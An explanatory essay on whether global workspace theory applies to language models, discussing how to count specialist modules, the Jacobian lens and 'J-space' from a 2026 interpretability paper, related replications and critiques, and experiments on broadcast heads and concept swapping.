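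Counting groups of neurons requires deciding where one group ends and another begins. One way is to use connection strength, measured by the virtual weights between neurons. Suppose that four neurons are linked in a chain, A to B with strength 0.9, B to C with 0.4 and C to D with 0.8. If we group neurons whose link is stronger than 0.5, we get two groups, AB and CD. A threshold of 0.3 gives one group, and a threshold of 0.85 gives three, because C and D separate. The number of groups therefore depends on the threshold as well as on the network. A clear gap between strong and weak connections would make the choice of threshold less arbitrary. Whether large language models have such gaps is an empirical question.

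Researchers can also group neurons by task, as Arora and colleagues did when they sorted neurons into six groups for the question about Dallas. But that number depended on the question and on how the researchers described the neurons. A different question would produce different groups, and some neurons would belong to several. Neurons that are active in almost every circuit would belong to all of the groups or to none.

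The brain may not be much easier to divide into specialists. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues say that the picture of the brain as a set of modules around a workspace is uncertain, contested and probably idealised. If so, we shouldn't expect a definite count for a neural network. But to apply the theory, we still need some reason to treat certain parts as specialists, and listing the architecture's components doesn't give us one.

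### Starting from the workspace

A more promising reply is to find the workspace first and define specialists as whatever exchanges information with it. This avoids choosing a unit size in advance, but it requires a way to identify the workspace without assuming a list of specialists.

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, proposed one. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) began with the information a model can put into words, because verbal report is a standard sign of conscious access in people. They made no claim about whether the models have experiences.

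Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream affects what the model says now or later. For layer ℓ, they compute

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the stream at layer ℓ and token position t, and h(final, t′) is the stream at the end of the network, at the same position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix that shows how much each entry of the final stream changes when an entry of the earlier one changes slightly. The average is over 1,000 prompts and all allowed pairs of positions. Multiplying J(ℓ) by the matrix that turns the final stream into token scores gives one vector for each token in the vocabulary, which the researchers call the J-lens vectors.

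Suppose that the stream has two entries. In one context, raising the first entry by a small amount increases the later score for "dog" 0.9 times as much, and in another context 0.3 times as much. For the second entry, the figures are 0.7 and 0.9. The averages are 0.6 and 0.8, so the J-lens vector for "dog" is (0.6, 0.8). If the stream is (3, 4), its reading for "dog" is

3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5

The averaging separates a general tendency to output "dog" from an effect that occurs in only one context. Ranking the readings for all tokens from highest to lowest gives a list of words that the current state tends to make the model output.

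### Basis, subspace or set of directions?

A layer has more J-lens vectors than dimensions, so the vectors are not a basis. Llama 3.1 8B has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so a lens with one vector per token would have about 31 vectors for every residual coordinate. Treating the vectors as a subspace doesn't work either, because together they can span the whole residual stream, and everything would then be part of the workspace.

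Gurnee and colleagues avoid this by limiting how many vectors can be combined. They define the J-space as the set of points reachable by adding at most a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative strengths. They call the set of vectors with this limit a sparse subframe. A frame is a set of directions that spans a space but may contain more directions than are needed to span it.

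For example, let the vectors for "dog", "cat" and "car" be (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and allow only one at a time. The J-space is then three rays from the origin. It contains (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their sum (1, 1), so it isn't a line or a plane. The point (−1, 0) is also excluded, because strengths can't be negative. For the stream (4, 3), the nearest point of the J-space is (2.88, 3.84), on the ray for "dog", and the remainder (1.12, −0.84) is outside the J-space. With 25 vectors allowed at a time, each choice of vectors gives a cone instead of a ray, and the J-space is the union of these cones.

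The J-space doesn't depend on the choice of residual coordinates. If we rotate the residual stream and the weights together, the J-lens vectors rotate too and every reading stays the same, so it passes the symmetry test that residual coordinates fail.

It still depends on other choices. The researchers call the limit of about 25 somewhat arbitrary, and the vocabulary comes from the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. "Blackmail" spans two tokens in the models they studied, so the lens shows only the fragment "black". Butlin and colleagues point out that "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may each have their own vector although they mean the same thing. They also distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical true workspace that it may only approximate. The size of the vocabulary and the number of vectors active at once both concern the messages, so neither is a count of specialists.

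### Privilege by content

The J-lens vectors have a kind of privilege in the outcome sense. They are special because of what they lead the model to output, not because of their position in a list of coordinates. Gurnee and colleagues tested this in several ways, running most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In one test, researchers obtained a vector for a concept from the model's activations on a prompt such as "Tell me about" followed by that concept. They split the vector into its J-space component, which held only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and the remainder. They then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and swapped one of the two components of that sport's vector for the same component of another sport's. Swapping the J-space component put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the remainder, with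 a change of the same size, did so in 5 per cent.

That result follows partly from the method, since the J-lens vectors are chosen for their effect on output. Questions with an unstated middle step are a harder test. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to identify the animal as a spider. When the researchers swapped the J-lens vector for "spider" with that for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. They again compared the two components, using 90 such questions. Swapping the J-space component produced the answer for the new middle step in 61 per cent of cases, and swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. The second figure fell to 6 per cent when they held the relevant J-space readings fixed, which suggests that most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-space.

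Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in his commentary. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it retrieves many facts, including that he played basketball, before it has determined which will be useful. Many earlier computations can produce the concept "basketball" and many later ones might need it, so it is efficient for all of them to use the same direction. Any shared direction would work, but the model sometimes has to output the word "basketball". Nanda guesses that this repeatedly pushes the shared direction towards the token's direction, while other influences cancel out. On this account, training determines the direction, which the architecture leaves open. Nanda also reports replicating the core findings in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, though he is not convinced of all the finer claims about the J-space's structure.

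In a post on the forum LessWrong that draws on a 2026 preprint, Guda looks for this kind of privilege but starts from a single token. At each layer, the method takes the output vector of the token the model actually predicts and removes the stream's component along it. It then sorts the remaining directions into three groups by how much the stream varies along them across prompts. D contains the directions with the most variation, followed by S and then F, which contains more than 99 per cent of the dimensions in nearly every model.

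Across ten instruction-tuned models, D had about 4 effective dimensions, and this number did not grow with the width of the residual stream. Models in the wider comparison had between 2,880 and 8,192 residual coordinates. This is another sign that the number of coordinates is a poor guide to how a model organises its computation. But 4 is not a better guide, since the corresponding figure averaged 13.6 on a more varied set of prompts.

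Guda also scrambled each group as models generated text, by applying a fixed random rotation within it at every new token. With D scrambled, the text diverged from the original after about one token on average. Divergence usually took several tokens with S scrambled, and about 23 with a random group of 12 directions scrambled. Scrambling D also changed the kind of response in 42 per cent of cases, compared with 9 per cent for S.

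These results show that the groups matter to different degrees, but they don't establish that closeness to the prediction is why. All the groups are perpendicular to the prediction vector, and "closer" refers only to their place in the ordering by variation. Scrambling directions with more variation moves the stream further, which could by itself produce earlier and larger changes. Guda's finding that the prediction vector lies 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation is also less striking than it may seem, because a random direction in a stream of 4,096 entries would be about 89 degrees from them.

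Comparing the same kind of variation with and without the prediction as a starting point gives better evidence. Guda measured how strongly the activations fold within each group and found steeper differences between groups than in an ordinary ordering by variation. On the most varied prompts, the ordinary ordering recovered only 46 per cent of the trend. The predicted token therefore seems to provide some information about how the stream is arranged, although the evidence that this arrangement controls behaviour is weaker than for the J-space.

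### Who reads the workspace?

If specialists are whatever exchanges information with the workspace, the J-space should help us find them. Gurnee and colleagues looked for components that read from it at three scales.

At the largest scale, the readers of a representation are tasks, such as naming a country's capital. The researchers wrote prompts asking for the capital, language or continent of France, and made the same swap in each, exchanging the J-lens vector for "France" with the one for "China". The model then gave China's capital, language and continent. Across 16 such functions, applied to countries, months, animals and numbers, 76 of 192 swaps put the expected answer first, and 101 did when the swap was twice as strong. Failures were most common when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space. Each function could be called a specialist, but the total of 16 would then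 depend on how many prompts the researchers wrote.

At the scale of the MLP layer, the researchers fed directions into the next layer's MLP and measured how long the output was, compared with the output for random directions. In the middle layers, the output for J-lens vectors was up to about ten times as long. For the value vectors of individual neurons, it was about the same length as for random directions. So the next MLP does not amplify what a typical neuron writes by itself, though several neurons together could write a J-lens vector. The researchers describe the measure as approximate, since the MLP may respond differently when the stream also contains other information.

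The attention head is the smallest unit in the main tests. The researchers measured how strongly each head transmits the J-lens vectors and whether each vector still resembles itself afterwards. They called the top 1 per cent of heads in the middle layers "broadcast heads". As a control, they applied the same random rotation to all the J-lens vectors, which preserved the angles between them, and left the weights unchanged. The best heads for the rotated vectors transmitted them much less well than the broadcast heads transmitted the originals, so the actual directions have a special relation to the weights. When the researchers switched off the broadcast heads, the model reported concepts planted in its activations 9 per cent of the time, down from 54 per cent. Switching off random heads in the same layers did not reduce the rate.

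Each test identifies readers of a different size, and none gives a natural count of them. The 1 per cent is a cut-off. In a stream with thousands of dimensions, almost every neuron's key vector overlaps at least slightly with almost every J-lens vector, so neurons read from the workspace to varying degrees, and counting the readers would again require a threshold.

The J-lens removes the circularity because it defines the workspace without mentioning specialists. But defining specialists by their contact with the workspace may leave out some of the best candidates. The researchers asked the model to continue a passage with lines of roughly equal length, which requires counting characters. No number appeared in the J-space, and replacing readings in the forties with ones in the sixties did not change where the line broke. When they asked for the length of the line instead, numbers appeared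 in the J-space, and the same replacement changed the answer from 46 to 65. The line-breaking routine behaves like a specialist in the theory, since it works without the workspace. Yet a definition based on exchange with the workspace would include it only in the second case, and even there a different routine might have supplied the number.

### Set, stream or workspace?

Dehaene and Naccache write that neither the architecture nor the training explicitly separates encapsulated modules from a workspace, but that this separation appears with training because it is useful. The experiments by Gurnee and colleagues support the existence of a workspace much better than that of encapsulated modules. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence that processing outside the J-space consists of clearly encapsulated modules, and that the models have no obviously separate input processors.

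Dehaene and Naccache also point out that the J-space is not a dedicated population of units. Their theory predicts that the brain has workspace neurons of a particular type, with long connections to distant areas. In the language model, the same units carry both the J-space and everything else, in overlapping directions. Dehaene and Naccache consider such details of implementation largely irrelevant to whether machines can process information consciously. That is reasonable for the difference between cells and directions, but it does not cover the specialists, because their independence is a claim about what the parts do, whatever they are made of.

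Their other doubts concern capacity and competition. The J-space holds around 25 active vectors, while human working memory is typically estimated at three or four items. But many of the vectors describe the same thing. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words were present at a time across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer. New topics quickly displaced old ones, but this doesn't show that specialists compete to put contents in the J-space, since Gurnee and colleagues don't know what causes a representation to enter it.

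Butlin and colleagues separate three increasingly strong claims. A model may have a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. These may form a privileged stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effect it has. The stream may also be a workspace in the full sense of the theory, connecting modules and broadcasting to all of them. They find the evidence for a set strong and the evidence for a stream suggestive. The wide influence of J-lens vectors is weaker evidence for a stream than it seems, because a method that looks for directions with large effects on output should find influential ones even if each works through its own mechanism.

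A full workspace requires modules, which language models may lack. Butlin and colleagues suggest that a language model may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in how sophisticated they are and how closely they are tied to one another. It is then unclear what broadcasting to everything would mean. In workspace theory, a computation that the workspace doesn't reach directly still belongs to a module that receives the broadcast. Without modules, many circuits might have no contact with the workspace.

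A direct test would check whether groups of neurons work in isolation. If a group is a specialist, disturbing other candidate groups should leave its function mostly intact, and it should contain the same neurons across many tasks. The line-breaking experiment comes close to this test, but it shows only that one routine does not depend on one set of directions. The routine could still depend on everything else in the residual stream, which every layer can read.
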